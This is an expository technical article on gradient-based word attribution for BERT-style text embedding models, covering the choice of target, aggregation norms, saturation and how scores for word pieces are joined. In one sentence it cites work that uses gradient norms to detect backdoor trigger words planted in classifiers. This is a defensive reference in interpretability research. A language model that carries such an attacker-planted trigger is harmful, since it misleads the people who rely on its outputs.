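# Gradient-based word attribution for BERT-style embedding models: aggregation, sign and saturated gradients

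## How a BERT-style embedding model works and what a gradient says about a word

Gradient-based word attribution methods estimate which words in a text a neural network's output depends on. They use the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each word inside the network. Researchers first applied them to text in classifiers, which assign a text to a category such as "positive review". The same calculation works on text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, its text embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Semantic search and topic modelling rely on these models. When a search system returns a document as the closest match to a query, the similarity score alone doesn't explain why the document matched. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) treat this lack of explanation as an urgent problem for the field in *Interpretable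 Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*.

Many embedding models descend from BERT, a network that Google researchers published in 2018. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was the most downloaded model of any kind on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, in a snapshot from 9 July 2026 (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). It had 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 models in the sample, although downloads count file retrievals and are only a rough guide to use. Sentence Transformers, the library that distributes the model, describes it in *Pretrained Models* as a general-purpose model trained, like its siblings, on more than a billion text pairs. It is small, with six layers, about 22 million parameters and embeddings of 384 coordinates.

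### From a sentence to a vector

To process the sentence "I hate the movie", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. It includes "hate" and "movie" but not "embeddings", which is split into the four pieces "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". The model also adds a special token before every text and a separator token after it, so the four-word sentence becomes six tokens.

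Each token then gets an input vector, the sum of three learned vectors:

$$x_i = w_i + p_i + s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for the vocabulary entry, $p_i$ is the vector for the position in the text, and $s_i$ is the segment vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text when the input is a pair. A single sentence has only one segment, so all six tokens get the same $s_i$. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales each token's vector to mean zero and variance one, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. This step recurs throughout the network and makes signed word scores harder to interpret.

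The vectors now pass through the encoder layers. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update one token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the value vectors with those weights. Several units called heads carry out this process, known as self-attention, in parallel. A fully connected network then processes their combined output. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) also describes a skip connection that carries each layer's input past the layer, followed by layer normalisation, both of which matter for derivatives.

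Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so after one layer the vector at the position of "hate" already contains information about "movie". After six layers no vector represents only one word, so a table that matches the final token vectors of two texts is weak evidence about the words themselves, as Opitz and colleagues point out. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue similarly against reading attention weights as word importance, because the weights describe one point in the computation, where each vector may already mix information from several words. They prefer methods that follow the whole path from output back to input, though their argument concerns classifiers.

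Six vectors leave the last layer, and pooling reduces them to one. In all-MiniLM-L6-v2 pooling is a plain average over the $n$ tokens of the text, special tokens included, after which the model scales the result to length one:

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad u = \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

where $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$. The usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For vectors of length one, the cosine equals the dot product $u \cdot v$, which is cheap to compute over millions of documents. Other BERT-based models take the final vector of the special first token and ignore the rest. In the table of models in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), E5 averages, while DiffCSE and UAE use the first token.

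BERT's pooled vectors make poor sentence embeddings without further training. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared cosine similarities with reference ratings of sentence pairs on seven datasets. Averaging plain BERT's final vectors gave a mean rank correlation of 54.81 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), and using the first-token vector gave 29.19. Both scored below the 61.32 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector that ignores context. After training on labelled sentence pairs with the pooling step in place, the base-sized BERT model reached 74.89. One can compute gradients just as easily without this training, but they then describe an embedding that captures similarity poorly.

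An average gives every final vector the same weight, but words can still differ in influence because the layers below the average treat tokens very unequally. Matela and Krüger (2026), in *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution*, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to group mentions of the same software across scientific papers. They feared that long metadata would dilute the software's name, so they wrote the name twice in each input. This raises the name's share of the average, but it may not raise the embedding's dependence on the name by the same proportion.

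### The derivative with respect to an input vector

A derivative describes the effect of an arbitrarily small change. Words can't change by small amounts, since the vocabulary has no word one per cent of the way from "hate" to "like", but the input vector for "hate" can. Adding 0.001 to one of its 384 coordinates slightly changes the embedding the model produces. Almost none of the nearby vectors correspond to a word, so a gradient describes how the model behaves on inputs that no actual text would produce.

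Differentiation also needs a single number to differentiate, the target. Let $f$ be the cosine similarity between "I hate the movie" and some fixed second text. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of $f$ with respect to the input vector $x_i$, which is the list of 384 partial derivatives for that token. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the input vectors,

$$f(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n) \approx f(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot \delta_i .$$

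This is the first-order approximation. If one token's vector moves by a small distance $\varepsilon$, the target changes by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$, with the largest change when the move is along $g_i$ or directly against it. Replacing "hate" with "like" also moves the vector, by the difference $\delta_i$ between the two words' vectors, but that step is long and the approximation may be badly wrong over it.

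Calculating the gradients takes little compute. A forward pass computes the target, and one backward pass applies the chain rule from the target down to the input vectors to get all the gradients at once. The example sentence has six input vectors of 384 numbers each, so this gives 2,304 derivatives. Erasing the words one at a time takes $n+1$ forward passes. People still give low compute as a reason for using gradients. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their word attributions, uses a gradient score partly because it takes a single forward and backward pass per sample. The full Jacobian of an embedding model, with derivatives for all 384 output coordinates instead of one target, takes 384 ordinary backward passes and contains 884,736 numbers for the example sentence.

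It helps to follow the backward pass through its first steps. With $v$ the fixed embedding of the second text, the derivative of the cosine $f$ with respect to the final vector of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = \frac{v - f\,u}{n\,\lVert e \rVert}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so under average pooling all six tokens receive the same derivative at the top of the network. Any difference between the gradients for "hate" and "the" arises further down, in the encoder layers and layer normalisation. Under first-token pooling, the derivative at the top is zero for every token except the first, and the words receive a gradient only through attention.

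For a very simple network one can write down what the layers do to it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the exact gradient for a classifier with a single attention layer that takes its output at the special first token. With one head, the gradient at a word's token $t$ is

$$g_t = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top c + \frac{c \cdot (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right],$$

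where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on the token, $v_t$ its value vector, $\bar v$ the attention-weighted average of all the value vectors, $q$ the query of the first token, $d$ the length of the query, $c$ the weights of the final linear step, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that produce values and keys. The bracket has two terms because a change in the input vector acts in two ways. It alters the content that the token passes on, and it alters how much attention the token gets, which matters only if its content differs from the average. The factor $\alpha_t$ multiplies both, so in this network a token with almost no attention has almost no gradient. That need not hold in a six-layer embedding model, which has skip connections, layer normalisation and many routes from each word to the output.

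### Sensitivity and contribution

A large gradient at "hate" means that the target would change a lot if the vector for "hate" moved a little. People who ask which words matter usually want to know instead how much of the target's present value is due to each word. Bastings and Filippova, following earlier work by Ancona and colleagues, distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input changes the output, from saliency, which is the effect of each input word on the prediction actually made. Many authors use "saliency" for both, so "contribution" is a clearer word for the second. Bastings and Filippova classify the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and gradient times input, the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$, as a measure of contribution.

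In a linear function the two have a simple relation. Let

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \cdot x_i .$$

The gradient at token $i$ is $a_i$, whatever the text. The token's contribution is $a_i \cdot x_i$, the amount by which $f$ falls when zeros replace the token's vector, and the contributions add up to $f - b$. Even in this linear case, ranking tokens by gradient length can give a different order from ranking them by contribution. For example, suppose one token has gradient $(3, 0)$ and input vector $(0.1, 0)$, while another has gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$ and input vector $(2, 1)$. The first token has the longer gradient (3 against about 0.7), but the second contributes more (1.5 against 0.3). If the first token's input vector were $(0, 2)$, at right angles to its gradient, its contribution would be zero and its sensitivity would still be 3.

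Gradient times input can also be derived by differentiating with respect to the word itself. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, noted that picking a word's vector from the vocabulary table is the same as multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient with the word's vector. It is the rate at which the target changes as the 1 increases slightly, say to 1.01. Their network had no position or segment vectors. BERT adds these to the word vector $w_i$ to form the input vector $x_i$, so the gradient is the same for both vectors, but its dot product with $w_i$ differs from its dot product with $x_i$.

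Once the function curves, $g_i \cdot x_i$ is only an estimate of the contribution, and so is any other score built from the gradient at one point. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) give an early example in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained three small sentiment classifiers, all recurrent networks (which process a text word by word), and looked at the size of the derivatives for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest of the three, the derivatives were large only in the second clause. Yet this classifier correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative and confidently labelled the second clause alone positive, so it must have relied on the first clause, where the derivatives were small. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes. Their example is a single sentence and an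 old kind of classifier, but the failure is general. A common form of it is saturation, where the target has stopped responding to small changes in a word that helped produce it.

### From image maps to word scores

The technique came to text from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". In a linear model, they took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. They extended this to deep networks with a first-order approximation of the score. The weight measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, but the pixel's contribution also depends on its value, so the weight alone is a safe measure of importance only if the pixels have comparable values. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar method in 2010. Their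 maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions.

Within months, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) applied the image method to words and sentences. Denil and colleagues tested the sentence version on film reviews. They kept the fifth of each review's sentences with the highest gradient scores and gave only those to a separate, simpler classifier. That classifier labelled 82.84% of reviews correctly, against 83.04% when given full reviews and 73.20% when given randomly chosen sentences. This is decent evidence that a classifier's gradient scores identify useful sentences, but weaker evidence about what the network that produced the scores relied on, since the accuracy was measured on a different model.

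All of these studies had an obvious target, because a classifier produces a score for each class. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that the earlier gradient methods it reviews also all explain a single number. An embedding model produces 384 unlabelled numbers, so the user must construct a target, and the word scores will depend on that choice. A similarity target depends on two texts at once, and Opitz and colleagues argue that scores for single words are not enough in that case.

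Even after the target is chosen, "hate" has 384 derivatives that must be reduced to one score, and different ways of reducing them give different results. Lopardo and colleagues compared the mean of the derivatives, two measures of the gradient's length, and gradient times input on one sentiment prediction. Only gradient times input marked any word as counting against the prediction. Someone who wants the important words across a thousand documents must also decide how to combine the scores and find out whether combining them cancels the noise in the individual gradients. Two other open questions are how often an embedding model has small derivatives on words it relies on, as the recurrent classifier of Li and colleagues did, and what test would reveal this.

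## Choosing the number to differentiate

There are several ways to turn the 384 numbers of a text embedding into a single target, and each answers a different question about the text. Most of them share one form. Let $J_i$ be the part of the Jacobian that belongs to token $i$, meaning the table of derivatives of the unit-length text embedding $u$ with respect to the input vector $x_i$. It has 384 rows, one for each coordinate of $u$, and 384 columns. If the target is the dot product of $u$ with some fixed vector $a$, then

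$$f = a \cdot u, \qquad g_i = J_i^\top a .$$

One backward pass gives $g_i$ for all the tokens, whatever $a$ is. *Jacobian Scopes*, which deals with language models that generate text, starts from the same formula. It scores each token by $\lVert g_i \rVert$ and treats the choice of $a$ as the choice of what to explain. For an embedding model the main options are these:

| Target | Formula | A large gradient at a word means that a small change there would |
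|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | $u_k$ | change the $k$-th number of the embedding |
| Sum of coordinates | $\sum_k u_k$ | change the total of the 384 numbers |
| Length before rescaling | $\lVert e \rVert$ | lengthen or shorten the pooled vector |
| Similarity to another text | $u \cdot v$ | move the text towards or away from that text |
| Similarity to a group's average | $u \cdot c$, with $c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j v_j$ | move the text towards or away from the group |
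| Difference between two similarities | $u \cdot v^{+} - u \cdot v^{-}$ | change how far one text leads the other as a match |
| Map coordinate | $\phi_1(u)$ | shift the text's point along one axis of a map |
| Whole Jacobian | $\lVert J_i \rVert_F$ | move the embedding in any direction at all |

### One coordinate, or the sum of them

Taking one coordinate means setting $a$ to zero everywhere except for a 1 in the $k$-th place. However, the axes of an embedding space are largely arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by the same rotation matrix $Q$ leaves every similarity and search result unchanged, because $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$. But it makes coordinate 17 a mixture of all 384 old coordinates, and the new coordinate's gradient may rank the words quite differently. A training objective built on cosine similarity has the same value for both versions, so it gives no reason to expect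 coordinate 17 to have a meaning. Some coordinate may still turn out to have a clear meaning, and its gradient is reasonable to examine once someone has established that meaning.

The sum of the coordinates is convenient but has the same defect as a single coordinate, because rotating the embeddings can change it without changing their cosine. It is convenient because PyTorch and similar software require the user to weight a vector's entries before running a backward pass from it, and adding them up is the quickest way to do this. In two dimensions, for example, the embeddings $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine of 0.96 and both sum to 1.4. Rotating them by 90° gives $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which still have a cosine of 0.96 but sum to −0.2 and 0.2.

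Summing the entries of $e$, the average of the final token vectors, has a second problem in BERT-style models. The last step before pooling is layer normalisation, which gives each token's vector a mean of zero before applying a learned scale and offset. If the scale were the same for all coordinates, the entries of every final token vector would add up to the same constant, and so would the entries of $e$. The gradient of that sum would then be zero for every word in every text. (After rescaling $e$ to length one, the sum would vary again, but only because the original length of $e$ varies.) Real models learn unequal scales, which is the only reason the gradient isn't exactly zero for $e$ before rescaling.

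### The length of the embedding

The vector $u$ has length one for every text, so the gradient of its length is zero at every word. A computer will return tiny rounding errors instead of exact zeros. If the program rescales the scores so that the largest is 1, these errors will look like ordinary importance scores.

Before rescaling, the length of $e$ varies. Its square is the average of $h_i \cdot h_j$ over all pairs of final token vectors. Layer normalisation keeps the lengths of those vectors fairly similar, so $e$ is long mainly when they point in similar directions. The gradient of the length therefore shows which words affect how closely the final token vectors align. Cosine similarity discards the length, so this gradient doesn't help explain why a document matched a query. Length does matter when a retriever ranks by the dot product of embeddings it has not rescaled, because a longer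 document vector can change the ranking.

In models that generate text, the length of the last hidden vector acts as a measure of confidence. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. Doubling the vector's length doubles every score, which concentrates the probability on the top candidates. *Jacobian Scopes* uses this length as one target to differentiate. Another is the vector's component along the direction in which the probabilities change fastest.

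The paper tested both targets on six language models and two datasets by replacing the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and recording how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations, one of the two targets beat the best older gradient method by a statistically significant margin, even though the older methods differentiated the correct token's own score, which should have given them an advantage. The margins were mostly small. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, when predicting a passage's last word, the summary score was −1.32 against −1.28 for the best older method and −0.26 for random removal (lower is better). These results hint that a broad target can find the words that a narrow one depends on. The result for length can't carry over to embeddings compared by cosine, because no later step uses their length.

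### Similarity to another text

For search, $u \cdot v$ is the natural target because the system ranks documents by it, and rotating the embedding space doesn't change it. A document's word scores then depend on the query, as they should, since the document may match one query on its subject and another on its place names.

This target fails when the second text is a fixed copy of the first. The similarity is then at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and the scores wrongly imply that the match depends on no word. The gradient of the length is zero for the same reason. Differentiating $u \cdot u = 1$ gives $J_i^\top u = 0$ for every token, so any target whose direction $a$ is $u$ has zero gradient. Near-copies have a milder form of this problem, which is a type of saturation.

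In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) chose this target for two embedding models used as retrievers. DRAGON is built on BERT-base, and Arctic Embed 2 is a larger multilingual model. They differentiated the dot product of the query and document embeddings with respect to one text at a time, keeping the other fixed. To check the scores, they masked a document's tokens one by one, first from highest score to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves. A random order scores about 0, and higher is better. They used 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, with five random passages each.

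| Scoring method | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative reference input to the real text. The −0.18 means that for Arctic Embed 2, the tokens with the lowest plain-gradient scores mattered more than those with the highest. All three rows use the same target, the number the system ranks by, so a word ranking can be worse than random even with the right target.

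Randl and colleagues then used integrated gradients to examine which words the retrievers relied on. Common and proper nouns made up over 70% of the top-scoring 30% of words for Arctic Embed 2 and about 50% for DRAGON. On PopQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia entities, 99.11% of the query's words appeared in the top-scoring half of the document's tokens for DRAGON, but only 29.68% for Arctic Embed 2. They conclude that both retrievers depend strongly on shared keywords. The DRAGON figure supports this, but the Arctic Embed 2 figure is much weaker support, since a query word that occurs in the document would have about a 50% chance of landing in the top half if the scores were random.

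### A group of texts, or one text against another

To find out why a document belongs with a group, such as the documents on one topic, one can use the group's average embedding $c$ as the second text. Because

$$u \cdot c = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u \cdot v_j ,$$

the gradient is the average of the gradients for the $m$ separate similarities, and it takes one backward pass instead of $m$. Rescaling $c$ to length one multiplies all the gradients by the same number and leaves the ranking of words alone.

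The similarity $u \cdot c$ is highest when $u$ points in the same direction as $c$, and its gradient there is zero. So the document nearest the centre of a topic, which is the one people would pick to illustrate it, tends to get small gradients that carry little information about its words. In a varied group, a word that moves the text towards half of the group and away from the other half can also get a score near zero.

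Garouani and Mothe (2026), in *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, used an average of this kind. They computed integrated gradients for each word of a query against each of the five top-ranked documents, then averaged each word's five scores. When the relevance score is a dot product, this gives the same result as using the five documents' average embedding as the target. For the query "What is actually in chicken nuggets?" the scores were 0.648 for "nuggets", 0.217 for "chicken" and below 0.02 for every other word. They asked a language model to rewrite the query using the scores, then searched again with the same retriever.

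On a biomedical collection, rewriting guided by the scores raised the ranking quality of the retriever SPLADE from 0.335 to 0.364 (on nDCG@10, a measure of the first ten results that runs from 0 to 1). Rewriting without the scores lowered it to 0.298. On a finance collection, guided rewriting lowered it slightly, from 0.341 to 0.337. The scores therefore seem to contain some useful information, but Garouani and Mothe did not try giving the language model shuffled scores, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the scores being right. When they kept only the words that scored above the query's mean, SPLADE's result on a collection of scientific claims fell from 0.677 to 0.309, so the low-scoring words evidently still contributed a good deal to retrieval.

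Users often want to know why one document ranked above another. The target is then the difference between the two scores, $u \cdot v^{+} - u \cdot v^{-}$, which has the direction $a = v^{+} - v^{-}$. A word that raises both scores equally gets a gradient of zero. If the two documents have identical embeddings, every gradient is correctly zero.

*Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how much difference the subtraction makes, though from a model far from BERT. UME-R1-7B embeds images, video and text, and has a mode that writes out some reasoning before producing the embedding. Compared with the mode without reasoning, this mode raised the similarity to the correct item for 56.6% of queries. But for 15.7% of all queries, it raised that similarity and raised the similarity to the closest wrong item even more, so the reasoning helped the match and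 hurt the ranking.

Fan and colleagues then computed word scores for the two similarities separately. The five strongest generated tokens for the correct item and the five strongest for the wrong one overlapped by 66.2% on average, measured as shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list. A list of important words for a single similarity would thus consist largely of words that also support, or at least affect, the wrong item. Replacing the shared tokens with padding increased the correct item's lead by 0.0027, which is tiny on the cosine scale but about half the average increase of 0.0056 from the reasoning as a whole. The difference between the two similarities looks like the better target for questions about ranking, but the overlap could be quite different in a BERT-style model.

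### A coordinate of a two-dimensional map

People often reduce embeddings to two dimensions and plot a collection as a map. They may then want to know which words put a document on the left rather than the right. If the map comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the collection varies most, the horizontal coordinate is a dot product with a fixed direction (minus a constant), so the formula for $g_i$ applies unchanged. Apart from its sign, which is arbitrary, this coordinate stays the same when the embedding space is rotated, because the principal directions rotate with the embeddings.

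Other maps are harder to differentiate. t-SNE positions all the documents jointly, so its standard form has no function $\phi$ that takes one embedding to one position. A common workaround is to train a small network to predict each document's position from its embedding, then differentiate the network. The word scores then also reflect the network's errors.

There is also a rotation problem in the map itself. The t-SNE objective depends only on distances between points, so a quarter turn gives an equally good map on which the words that mattered for "left or right" now matter for "up or down". Word clouds made from the gradients of one axis inherit this arbitrariness. Using both axes removes it. The score

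$$\sqrt{\left\lVert \frac{\partial \phi_1}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert \frac{\partial \phi_2}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert^2}$$

takes two backward passes and stays the same however one turns the map. Alternatively, one can differentiate the position along a line from one cluster to another, which at least has a meaning that the user chose.

### The whole Jacobian

Sometimes there is no second text, and the question is simply which words the embedding depends on. The Frobenius norm of a token's part of the Jacobian combines its derivatives for all the coordinates:

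$$\lVert J_i \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{384} \sum_{l=1}^{384} \left( \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x_{il}} \right)^2 } .$$

Rotating the embedding space turns $J_i$ into $QJ_i$, which changes the direction of each column but not its length, so the norm stays the same.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, applied a similar measure to the vectors inside BERT. They ran 408 sentence pairs through the pre-trained model without fine-tuning it for sentence similarity. For the hidden vector at each position and layer, they computed the norm of its derivatives with respect to each token's input vector, then divided each norm by their sum to get that token's share. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would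 have been under 2%. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

These figures measure how thoroughly BERT mixes its words before pooling. The shares that Brunner and colleagues call "contributions" are normalised sensitivities. Brunner and colleagues also write the measure as an $L_2$ norm, which for a matrix could mean either the Frobenius norm or the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and the two can rank tokens differently. In plain BERT, the first token's vector was most sensitive to words near the separator between the two sentences, which matters for models that pool by taking that token. Brunner and colleagues think this sensitivity comes from pre-training, in which BERT had to judge whether the second sentence followed the first.

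The Frobenius norm also rescues the comparison of a text with itself. For vectors of length one, the loss of similarity equals half the squared distance, so if token $i$'s input vector moves by a small $\delta$,

$$1 - u(x_i + \delta) \cdot u(x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert u(x_i + \delta) - u(x_i) \rVert^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert J_i \delta \rVert^2 .$$

This averages $\varepsilon^2 \lVert J_i \rVert_F^2 / 768$ over all directions of a step of length $\varepsilon$. Self-similarity has zero gradient but nonzero curvature, and the squared norm measures how much a small random disturbance of the token would reduce similarity to the original text on average.

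*Jacobian Scopes* uses the same approach for next-token probabilities. The divergence between the original and disturbed probabilities has its minimum, zero, when there is no disturbance, so the paper also has to use a second-order approximation. The result is a sum over directions of the hidden vector, each weighted by how strongly it affects the probabilities. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the heaviest direction had about 37% of the total weight, and using 256 directions instead of one improved the test scores only marginally. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, so the sum becomes the squared Frobenius norm and there is no dominant direction to use as a shortcut.

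Computing the norm exactly takes 384 backward passes, but a few random ones give an estimate. Draw a vector $r$ of 384 independent standard normal numbers, treat it as fixed, and differentiate $r \cdot u$. The gradient at token $i$ is $J_i^\top r$, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_i^\top r \rVert^2 = \sum_{k,l} (J_i J_i^\top)_{kl}\, \mathbb{E}[r_k r_l] = \sum_k (J_i J_i^\top)_{kk} = \lVert J_i \rVert_F^2 .$$

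The middle step holds because $\mathbb{E}[r_k r_l]$ is 1 when $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. With $K$ passes, one averages the $K$ squared lengths for each token and takes the square root of that average. Averaging the lengths themselves would underestimate the result, by a proportion that varies between tokens.

The number of passes needed, $K$, depends on how many directions the embedding can move in when the token changes. For the squared norm, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K\rho_i)}$, where $\rho_i = \lVert J_i \rVert_F^4 / \lVert J_i J_i^\top \rVert_F^2$ acts as an effective number of directions. With ten passes, the error is about 45% if changing the token can move the embedding along only one line ($\rho_i = 1$), and 10% if it can move the embedding equally in 20 directions ($\rho_i = 20$). Repeating the estimate with new random vectors shows whether the ranking of words is stable.

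The embeddings in a collection may hardly vary along some directions. Treating all directions equally then gives a high score to a word that moves an embedding only along those, even though the word doesn't affect any ranking. To correct for this, each random vector $r$ can be the difference between the embeddings of two documents drawn at random from the collection. The same procedure then estimates a weighted norm in which each direction counts in proportion to how much the embeddings vary along it.

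## From a gradient vector to one score per word

Whatever the target, the backward pass gives each token 384 derivatives, and a list of important words needs a single number for each. Let $g$ be the gradient at one token, with coordinates $g_1,\dots,g_d$, and let $x$ be that token's input vector. Most studies use one of four scores:

$$\lVert g \rVert_1 = \sum_k |g_k|, \qquad \lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k, \qquad g \cdot x = \sum_k g_k x_k .$$

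The L1 norm, the L2 norm (the gradient's length), the mean, and gradient times input ("the product" for short) each turn a word's gradient vector into one score. The norms are never negative, but the mean and the product can be.

Each score corresponds to a different way of moving the input vector. The L2 norm gives the largest change in the target for a small step of fixed length. The L1 norm gives the largest change when each coordinate can move independently by up to a fixed amount. The mean reflects the effect of adding the same amount to every coordinate, and the product reflects the effect of multiplying every coordinate by the same factor, such as 1.01.

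Researchers still disagree about which to use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm as a baseline for tracing generated text back to its sources. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use the L2 norm to find trigger words that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. *ABLE* uses the product.

### A worked example

Suppose the input vectors have only two coordinates. Token A has gradient $(0.6, -0.8)$ and input vector $(1, 0.5)$, and token B has gradient $(0.3, 0.3)$ and input vector $(1, 1)$. The last two columns of the table show the scores after rotating the input space by about 53°.

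| Score | A | B | A, rotated | B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| L2 norm | 1.0 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Mean | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both norms rank A first, and the product ranks B first. The reason is clear from another way of writing the product,

$$g \cdot x = \lVert g \rVert_2 \, \lVert x \rVert_2 \cos\theta ,$$

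where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the input vector. For B the two vectors point the same way, so the cosine is 1. For A they are almost at right angles and the cosine is only 0.18, which more than cancels the advantage of the longer gradient.

The rotation matters because the axes of the input space are partly arbitrary, like those of the embedding space. Suppose we multiply every input vector by a rotation matrix $R$ and undo the rotation before the first layer. The model still gives every text the same embedding, but the gradient at each token changes from $g$ to $Rg$. The L2 norm and the product stay the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and $(Rg)\cdot(Rx) = g \cdot x$. The L1 norm and the mean change, and in the example the two tokens swap order when ranked by the mean.

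For the L1 norm this is a small problem in practice. The L1 norm always lies between the L2 norm and $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm. If the 384 coordinates of each gradient are roughly normally distributed, the L1 norm is close to 15.6 times the L2 norm for every token, and the two norms rank tokens almost identically. The rankings differ when some tokens have gradients concentrated in a few coordinates.

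The mean has a worse defect in BERT-style models. The input vector $x$ goes straight into layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of its coordinates. Adding 0.01 to all 384 coordinates therefore has no effect on anything the model computes afterwards, and so

$$\sum_k g_k = 0 .$$

The plain mean of the gradient's components is zero for every token of every text, whatever the target, so ranking tokens by it only ranks rounding errors. Taking the gradient after the first layer normalisation gives nonzero means, but they still depend on the choice of axes. Layer normalisation also cancels most of the effect of scaling an embedding vector, which makes the product of gradient and embedding a worse score.

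The terms "mean" and "gradient times input" can also refer to different calculations. Li and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the derivatives, which gives the L1 norm divided by $d$ and so ranks tokens in the same order as the L1 norm. Software libraries often return the separate products $g_k x_k$, so the user has to combine them. Averaging them gives the dot product of the gradient and the input, divided by $d$. Taking their L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_k (g_k x_k)^2}$, gives a different score, which has no sign and changes under rotation. In the example it ranks A first, 0.72 to 0.42, and after the rotation it ranks B first, 0.59 to 0.20. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a software library for models that generate text, takes the L2 norm for all its gradient methods, including gradient times input.

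### Joining the pieces of a word

BERT's vocabulary splits many words, so one word can have several scores. Sarti and colleagues call this kind of aggregation "fundamental but often overlooked". Researchers join the pieces in different ways:

- *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the scores. It uses SHAP values, which sum to the model's output minus a reference value, and adding the pieces preserves that property.
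- *More Than Words* (2021) averages them, for instance over the three pieces "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" of "ailments" (the # marks show that a piece continues a word).
- *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, so that methods which split words differently can be compared with the same human annotations.

Sarti and colleagues took only the first token's score for Turkish job titles of several tokens, such as *bilim insanı* (scientist).

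*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports L2 norms for a few film-review sentences in a BERT sentiment classifier. In "a sometimes tedious film", the piece "ted" scores 7.1 and "##ious" 3.9. In "this movie is maddening", "madden" scores 7.5 and "##ing" 1.7.

| Rule | "tedious" | "maddening" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Joint length | 8.1 | 7.7 |
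| Next-highest word in the sentence | 4.8 ("sometimes") | 2.1 ("movie") |

The joint length is the square root of the sum of the squared L2 norms of the gradients for a word's pieces. It equals the L2 norm of those gradients joined into one long vector, so it is the natural extension of the L2 norm to whole words.

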